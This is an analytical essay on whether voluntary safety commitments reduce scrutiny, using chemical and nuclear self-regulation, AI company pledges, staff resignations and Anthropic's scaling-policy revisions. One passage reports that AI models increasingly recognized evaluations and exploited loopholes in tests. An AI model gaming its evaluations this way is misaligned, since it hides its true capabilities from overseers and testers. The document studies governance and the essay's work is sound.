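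Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, which make a company more likely to join but affect a plant's pollution in no other way. One set of instruments came from a company's other plants. In their example, local pressure might force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Promising to cut pollution then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. For companies with only one plant, they used other factors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

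Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equaled roughly four years of progress. This is the strongest evidence that a voluntary program made companies perform worse than they would have without it.

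The estimate depends on the instruments, though. If Dow has to spend heavily in New Jersey, it may have less money for Louisiana, and pollution there could rise for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. The method would then wrongly attribute that rise to the program. An earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, found no reliable average effect on pollution per worker and showed increases of 7–9% in only a few of its analyses. Both versions indicate that the program did not make members cleaner, but the published 15.9% is less certain than it looks.

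### Fewer accidents at the same program's plants

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) reported in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that Responsible Care had made members' plants safer. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants still had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. But if the companies that joined were more dangerous to begin with, they might have had even more accidents without the program.

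Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that the law already required it to cut. Joining cost less for companies with a high share, and they argued that equipment for cleaning exhaust gases has little to do with preventing explosions or falls. They estimated that the program prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, gave an estimate of 0.66. That is a reduction of about 29% if members would otherwise have had 2.25 accidents per 100 plants instead of 1.59.

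The smaller estimate is easier to believe. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the larger one is significant only at the 10% level. It also implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the program, almost four times the rate at other plants. The corresponding figure for accidents involving chemical leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the codes is 6.70. These accidents are a subset of all accidents, so both figures can't be right. Each came from a separate model, and the contradiction shows how imprecise the models were.

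The two papers point in opposite directions, but both could be right. According to the slides, preventing accidents costs little and saves money, because accidents bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Much of the work only requires managers to be attentive, and workers want to avoid accidents anyway. Responsible Care helped by making chief executives sign annual reports, requiring plants to audit themselves, and holding quarterly meetings where executives from leading companies could press the others to comply. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often requires new equipment, and since the law didn't restrict many of the chemicals, a company might get nothing back for the expense.

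If this explanation is right, a voluntary program speeds up work that members already have a reason to do but does much less for costly work that mainly benefits outsiders. At an AI developer, the first kind might include preventing embarrassing chatbot mistakes, and the second might include delaying a profitable model.

Another explanation, closer to licensing, is that managers who concentrated on accidents may have paid less attention to pollution, just as executives at Texas City worked on minor injuries while leaks increased. To test this, researchers would have to check whether pollution rose at the plants that cut accidents most. The two studies analysed accidents and pollution separately, so their results don't show whether this happened.

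### Adding outside inspectors

If members did less because nobody checked them, outside checks should have helped. The industry replied to Lenox's criticism in 2002 by pointing to a new management system and a security program with third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed certification from an independent body.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

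Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit. But the results are a warning about the limits of outside audits. An auditor may confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without checking whether its waste has fallen, or confirm that the company meets an undemanding standard.

King's later advice, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, is to combine impartial checks with outside pressure. He found that effective programs also have someone to discipline members, either a government threatening to regulate or campaigning organizations with the power to hurt them. A certifier can report a failure, but someone else has to penalize the member for it.

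### How nuclear operators check each other

American nuclear operators built a much stronger program, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years, watch people work, and grade the plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so plants with bad grades pay more.

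Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book King and Lenox summarize, concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He also called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute has twice given the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a plant to shut down. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked losing its income.

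Other conditions helped. There were few operators, and they hardly competed with one another because the government regulated electricity prices. So they lost little by sharing what they learned. They also knew that another meltdown anywhere might close all their plants, which gave each a strong interest in the others' conduct.

The institute's own effect on safety is hard to measure because every operator joined at about the same time and the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost a whole industry adopts a program at once, there are no similar companies outside it to compare with the members. The nuclear program is therefore more useful as an example of strong enforcement than as evidence of how much enforcement helps.

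Like nuclear power, AI has a few leading companies, and an accident at one could bring regulation on all of them. But the companies compete fiercely, and an OpenAI engineer inspecting Google's safeguards would learn valuable secrets, so peer inspections would be hard to arrange. The United States also has no commission that licenses AI models and can shut them down. The European Union comes closer with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet duties in the EU's AI Act, and a signatory that ignores the code still has to satisfy the law.

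### What AI companies have promised

Bengio and colleagues note that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Four programs have involved most of the leading American developers.

| Program | Members | Main terms | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect model weights, share information on risks, report what models can and can't do | No inspections or penalties |
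| Frontier Model Forum (since 2023) | Founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Develop common safety practices, fund research, exchange information on threats | No inspections or penalties |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, hold back a model that can't be kept within them | No inspections or penalties |
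| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Four layers of safety controls and audits | Outside auditors, but no penalties |

The 2023 White House commitments covered eight areas, including watermarks that identify AI-generated content and research on bias and privacy. The companies promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies said the commitments would apply until regulations covered much the same issues. This resembles the chemical industry's bargain with the public, in which companies regulated themselves in the hope of less government regulation.

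The Frontier Model Forum is the closest to an ordinary trade association. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in models. This could spread good practice, which King and Lenox thought was one way a program might work without sanctions. But the forum doesn't grade its members as the nuclear institute does, so it puts little pressure on a company that lags behind.

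The companies that signed the Seoul commitments went further and promised not to develop or release a model at all if they can't keep its risk below their thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, much as members of Responsible Care chose their own waste targets. A company can therefore keep its promise by setting a threshold so high that no model will reach it.

The promise was also vague enough for people to dispute whether it had been kept. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, published by Time in August 2025, describes a complaint that Google DeepMind released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and there was no agreed inspector to settle the dispute.

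The accord of September 2026 goes further than the earlier programs because it adds outside auditors. The companies also agreed to internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). The accord was then five days old, so it was too soon to tell whether anyone would comply.

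The accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model of a race between three labs, it wouldn't slow anyone down. Audits could still reduce risk by making labs put more effort into safety, but they wouldn't reduce what each lab gains from speeding up. A pledge to limit speed would also do little unless it bound every lab, because if one lab slows to the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

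Responsible Care raises a different doubt, since outside certifiers made no measurable difference there. The accord's auditors may do better if they test the companies' models and security themselves instead of checking that procedures exist. What happens after a bad audit matters more. A company could publish the result, and customers or Congress might react, but the accord itself attaches no consequences to a bad result.

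### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed checklist of actions and awarded points based on each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

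A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. Some companies don't develop powerful models, and a company with good security may have reasons not to describe it. The same method would have given a good score to a polluter with well-written reports. Still, protecting weights is expensive and customers never see it, and the chemical studies suggest that companies would neglect that sort of commitment.

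In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores mostly measure how much the companies promised, so a company could follow its framework in full and still score badly.

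### Breaking a promise and becoming less careful

Neither study shows that companies became less careful because they signed. Suppose the invented developer joins a program and promises to spend at least ten days reviewing each feature. It used to spend twelve, but competition would have cut that to seven if it hadn't joined. If reviews now take eight days, the developer has broken its promise, although the program made it more careful. If they take five, the program made it less careful. If they take seven, the program had no effect. A study of compliance would count all three as failures, because it compares the length of reviews with the ten days promised and not with the seven days they would have taken without the program.

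The opposite mistake is also possible. If the developer had promised only four days of review and spent five, it would count as fully compliant, even though joining had shortened its review by two days.

Estimating what would have happened without a program requires comparing members with companies that didn't join. The chemical industry had more than a thousand such companies, and researchers still disagreed about whether they were a fair comparison. Most of the leading American AI developers signed the 2023 commitments within a few months of each other, so there are almost no companies to compare them with. The nuclear institute has the same problem.

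A comparison between members and non-members would also miss any harm that a program does to the whole industry. Opponents of Responsible Care, drawing on the trade association's confidential documents, have described it as a publicity effort to prevent regulation. If that effort had worked, non-members would have escaped stricter rules too, and both groups could have polluted equally but more than they would have under those rules. For AI, this may be the more important way voluntary commitments could loosen scrutiny. A legislator who believes that companies are already policing themselves may see less need for a law, even if nobody inside those companies feels reassured or entitled to do less.

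## What do people who worked at AI companies say?

Since 2024, several employees have left OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly explained why. Most describe commercial pressure, with safety work losing out to products or to the race with rivals. Two accounts come closer to the idea that safety work reduces scrutiny. David Robinson described a company confident that it could fix its mistakes after release. Shaya Zarkesh described one whose staff thought they were the responsible ones and so had to stay ahead. Neither claims that having a safety team made colleagues careless.

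### Safety work that lost the argument

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In July 2023 the company put him and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a "superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and Kahn soon reported that it had never received the promised fifth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

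The 2023 announcement gave readers good reason to overestimate OpenAI's safety work. Leaders may also have felt so good about promising the team computing power that they didn't mind breaking the promise, which would be moral licensing. But the same chips could train and run products, so commercial pressure explains the shortage just as well. OpenAI probably would not have given the team more computing power if it had promised none.

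Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. That August he told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 employees who had worked on AGI safety, about 16 remained. He thought the others had been "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

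OpenAI broke up the superalignment team when Leike left. If having the team had made OpenAI less careful elsewhere, product reviews should have become stricter afterwards, but neither Leike nor Kokotajlo describes such a change. This test is imperfect because OpenAI announced a new safety committee within two weeks, and whatever drove the researchers out may also have been speeding up launches.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date in May. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Planning the party first suggests that the company expected the tests to find nothing, which is the attitude Rae and Alexander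 warned about. OpenAI had published the first version of its safety framework five months before the launch. The framework didn't prevent the schedule from shortening the tests, but some of them might not have existed without it.

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tried out a version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He had heard this secondhand, but Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a 2025 Atlantic article that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the article, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before OpenAI's directors dismissed him in November 2023. The directors already knew of a breach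 of the Deployment Safety Board's rules. OpenAI rehired Altman within days, and a law firm that investigated for the company concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal.

Two resignations in February 2026 are harder to classify. Mrinank Sharma had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and had worked on defences against the use of AI to make biological weapons. In his farewell letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, he wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, so he may not have meant only commercial pressure. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

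Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. In an essay for the New York Times, Hitzig wrote that she expected the first advertisements to follow those rules but feared that later ones would not, because the income would give the company a strong reason to override them. If this forecast is right, the published rules will have reassured users for longer than they should have.

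Another economist, Tom Cunningham, had accused OpenAI in an internal message of turning his research team into a propaganda arm, according to Landymore. He also said the company discouraged research critical of AI's effects. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told colleagues in response that a company that puts AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish on problems. If Cunningham was right, OpenAI was reassuring outsiders with research that should have found harms, and it could lose a source of warnings while appearing to invest in one.

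### Releasing first and strengthening safeguards later

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He resigned at the end of September 2026 and published an essay in the Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* describes as releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable.

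OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment as a way to learn from small failures before large ones become possible. This argument is reasonable while failures stay small. Suppose each release causes one unforeseen failure, and engineers fix the fault perfectly, but only after it has harmed people. If the first failure harms 100 people and each new model's failure harms five times as many as the last, the third harms 2,500 and the fifth 62,500.

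Robinson traced the approach to a safety culture that "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. This fits the reassurance explanation, because staff who trust the company to fix a fault have less reason to look for it beforehand. It also resembles the agent software whose developers could check less because they could easily reverse an agent's mistakes. But Robinson also described a company sprinting from one launch to the next, which sounds like commercial pressure. Even someone in his job would find it hard to separate optimism from haste, because each makes the other easier to accept.

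He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, which paraphrases the essay in Chinese, adds that staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes. He also pointed to a training run that staff didn't stop until two and a half hours after a monitor had raised the alarm. That is much too slow for a company that relies on fixing problems quickly.

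OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. It said it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. A company can add monitors because it expects to keep releasing first, so OpenAI could be right about all of this without having answered Robinson's point about the culture.

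Robinson didn't blame the safety reports for the lack of care, although he was well placed to do so. His team produced one every three and a half months on average, so visible safety work kept pace with the launches, but he thought the company's level of care had not kept up. Licensing and false assurance would predict this pattern, but it would also appear at a company that simply hired good report writers while rushing its engineers.

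### The safer company has to stay ahead

Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until around the end of August 2026, first doing research on training models to use computers and later leading an internal research infrastructure team. That November, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that Anthropic's founders had sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks. But he argued that people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay ahead.

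He thought this helped explain how Anthropic's strategy had changed. At first the company doubted whether it should do research that makes models more capable at all. Later it wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing toward AI that improves itself as desirable. He gave two examples of safety policies that Anthropic dropped under competitive pressure. It removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no record of what a customer sends its models. Zarkesh doesn't explain why he counts ending zero data retention as a safety policy, but stored records presumably make misuse easier to detect.

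To illustrate his argument, suppose staff believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if their company leads the field and 20% if a rival does, and that their company has a 70% chance of leading. The overall risk is then 13%. A longer safety review would cut the risk under their company's leadership to 8%, but the delay would reduce its chance of leading to 40%. The overall risk would rise to 15.2%, so skipping the review looks like the responsible choice. If they believed the risk under a rival was 12% instead, the review would lower the overall risk slightly, from 10.6% to 10.4%, and they should do it.

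The review is the same in both cases, and only the staff's opinion of the rival has changed. Zarkesh noticed the same thing about Anthropic, where the more charitably staff viewed competitors, the harder it became to justify their own speed. He thought this gave them an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. He admitted that he hadn't appreciated the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

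Jacob Coxon gave a similar account two months earlier. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* also includes his posts in translation. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in how much was at stake. At Anthropic they had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which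 could help to justify pushing ahead.

This resembles moral credentials, where a good record makes a later act stop looking like a lapse, because Anthropic's safety research is much of the reason its staff can think of themselves as the responsible ones. But that belief leads to compromise through an argument about consequences, which a person could accept without having done anything good. Zarkesh's argument excuses a compromise only if it helps the company stay ahead, whereas licensing should also excuse carelessness that brings no advantage, such as leaving old privacy flaws unrepaired in a product with no competitors. Both his examples involve policies that lost Anthropic customers or slowed it down, so they fit commercial pressure, made easier to accept by a moral argument.

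That help could matter a great deal, because employees who joined a company out of worry about AI might refuse to skip a review for profit but agree to skip it to keep a worse company from winning. If so, staff would resist commercial pressure less at a developer with a strong reputation for safety than at one with none. Researchers could test this by comparing Anthropic with a similar company whose staff don't think of themselves as the responsible ones, but Coxon, who worked at both companies, thought neither was responsible.

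Zarkesh also worried about agreements between companies. OpenAI had just published figures on how well its successive models predict text, which AI companies normally guard closely, as a possible basis for limiting the pace of development. He took this as a sign of good faith, although he conceded that OpenAI might prefer a measure that suits its position. Every such measure has real flaws, and he feared that Anthropic would find a reasonable objection to each. Anthropic's confidence in its own safety could then weaken checks on the whole industry as well as on itself.

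Anthropic had already answered the general charge. After Coxon's resignation, Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the company had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Stanciuc quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. This is good evidence that Anthropic's own safety researchers haven't been falsely reassured. Employees in other departments know less about the unsolved problems and could still feel reassured.

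### When caution won

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI and helped launch its coding agent, Codex, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that safety was more of a concern there than outsiders might guess. He said many people worked on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, fewer worked on AI that seeks power, and most of this work wasn't published. If licensing depends on an audience, as the pooled experiments suggest, unpublished work should loosen scrutiny less than published work, though colleagues like French-Owen were still an audience for it. He also wrote that his team took Codex from the first lines of code to launch in seven weeks, but he didn't say whether a safety review affected that schedule.

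OpenAI did delay the launch of its 2025 open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run. Altman said in July that the company needed time for more safety tests. Aidan Clark, who led the work, said that OpenAI's standard for such a model was high and that the company couldn't withdraw it later. The model came out in August. The delay fits Robinson's diagnosis well, because OpenAI took extra time over a model that it couldn't fix after release. Safety staff may also have asked for the delay, but neither man said so.

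Several critics also credit the companies with restraint. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but that he feared people under pressure to race would "skip steps in the oversight process" in the future. Zarkesh praised Anthropic for admitting outside evaluators, delaying the start of its next major training run, and moving a substantial number of researchers from improving models to safety. These concessions are more credible than the same claims from a spokesperson, since both men were arguing against the company.

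*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes the concerns of people still working at the two companies. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that both companies had far more powerful models than they had released, and that many employees no longer thought these could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

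By this account the companies had so far held the models back, so the sources were mostly worried about a decision the companies hadn't made. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. One proposal in the debate was to keep the most capable models for the companies' own use, and people who assume unreleased models are contained could relax too early. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the summer's attack on the software platform Hugging Face.

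### How much weight the accounts can bear

People who resign and write about it don't represent the staff as a whole. Suppose one employee in ten thinks a company is careless, and these employees are 50 times as likely as the others to leave and publish their reasons. About 85% of the published accounts would then be critical. If half the staff thought the company was careless, the share of critical accounts would rise only to 98%. Resignation letters are almost useless for estimating how common a view is, though one specific, checkable letter can still show that something happened.

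The people who stay at a company are a selected group too. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it, but the silence of people who left earlier is weak evidence that they were satisfied. Fear may still keep people quiet. ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers days before Robinson's essay appeared, accusing them of sharing sensitive information with outsiders. ynet saw the timing of Robinson's resignation as a sign of growing tension between OpenAI's management and its internal overseers, though Bot Mutiny notes that the news site TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals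 and the resignation.

Financial incentives mostly discourage criticism, so criticism that costs the speaker money is more likely to be sincere. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies. Sincere critics can still be wrong about decisions they didn't see, and they have other motives. Landymore remarks that resignation letters can also advertise the author's next venture.

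| Person | Knew first-hand | Had to infer or predict | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | His team's shortage of computing power | Why leaders favored products | Commercial pressure |
| Kokotajlo | Colleagues leaving safety work | How OpenAI would behave near AGI | Commercial pressure |
| French-Owen | Building and launching Codex | How much other teams' safety work achieved | None, since he describes care |
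| Sharma | Research on safeguards | Unclear, since he gave no examples | Unclear |
| Hitzig | OpenAI's research and early policies | How later advertisements would work | Commercial pressure |
| Coxon | Pretraining at both companies | Future corner-cutting | Commercial pressure |
| Robinson | Safety reports for 12 launches | How bad future failures would be | Reassurance and commercial pressure |
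| Zarkesh | Almost two years of working at Anthropic | Leaders' motives | Commercial pressure, with something close to licensing |

Commercial pressure appears most often in the last column partly because it is the easiest of the five explanations to witness. A safety researcher who asks for more computing power and doesn't get it remembers the refusal. Reassurance is harder to notice, because an engineer who assumes that the safety team has checked a feature doesn't realize that nobody did. Licensing by credentials is even harder to report, because people don't see their own lapses as lapses. Zarkesh recognized his own bias only after months away from Anthropic.

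Most of these people worked on safety or research rather than on ordinary products. They could see whether safety work had enough money and authority, but they were badly placed to see whether a product manager had become less careful because of that work. French-Owen built products but wrote about safety only in general terms. None of the eight describes what product teams assumed the safety staff had already checked.

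## What do the companies' own records show?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, and some have published detailed accounts of their own accidents. These documents and press reports describe several occasions since 2024 when scrutiny weakened or turned out to be missing. The usual reason is competition or an oversight, and companies rarely cite their safety work as a reason. The same records describe companies tightening scrutiny at considerable cost, sometimes before any outsider had complained.

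### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently been giving its staff and outside testers days instead of months to check new models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

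OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is one of the few cases where a company says that better safety tools led to shorter checks. If OpenAI is right, this is the justified shift of effort described at the start. But automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of, and those probably did not include the problems that took two months to find. Bengio and colleagues add that reliable testing became harder in this period because models more often recognized tests and exploited loopholes in them.

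In October 2024, Anthropic also extended the longest allowed gap between full assessments of a model from three months to six. It said the shorter gap had forced teams to test frequently instead of thoroughly. That is plausible, and a count of tests or days doesn't measure scrutiny very well.

Companies also reduced what outsiders could check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. This led to the lawmakers' complaint described in the section on voluntary programs. A Google manager had explained that the model was "experimental". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, and a spokesperson said it didn't need one because it was not among the most advanced ("frontier") models. Meta's document for Llama 4, published the same month, described tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no scores. xAI released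 Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document about six weeks later.

A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before launch. But Google and OpenAI each justified publishing less about a new model by saying it fell outside the category of models they usually reported on. OpenAI's explanation is easier to defend, since GPT-4.1 may have added little risk beyond models it had already reported on. Google's is weaker because labeling a model "experimental" doesn't protect the public once people can use it.

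### What Anthropic promised about pausing

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains what Anthropic would do if a model needed "ASL-3" protections, which guard against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state groups, before they were ready. It would first use temporary measures of equal strength. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the weakness was in security. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

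Anthropic qualified the promise in a footnote. It might lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would say publicly how great the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate. Readers who knew only the headline promise could easily have thought it was unconditional.

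Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections. It removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with permanent access to the weights, from the list of thieves that the security standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick a model than to steal it. The change made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply, although a company would also be most likely to notice an unnecessary requirement at that point.

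Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it promises to match them. In any other situation, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to.

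Anthropic's old policy was to pause unless a rival's behavior gave it a reason not to, but under the new one it will continue unless its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful. The race models predict that neither condition will be common, because a leader that can't see its rivals' progress will seldom be sure of its lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had often failed to show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. American policy had turned toward competitiveness, and the strictest security might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor reported that an executive had told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quoted a company statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and the lack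 of effective regulation.

These reasons fit commercial pressure much better than licensing. But Anthropic also argues in its official policy that if careful developers paused and others didn't, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". So its safety work is part of its case against promising to stop. Zarkesh described the same argument, and it may be correct.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the revision the policy's most significant yet. But Anthropic made it before reaching the higher thresholds, so the company withdrew a promise of future restraint and, as far as the documents show, did not end a pause or cancel a test.

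Anthropic also added new checks. It must now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and in some cases outside experts must review them. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the policy, the power to demand such a review. In July it narrowed internal access to the full reports, which must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely, but the change leaves fewer colleagues able to spot an error.

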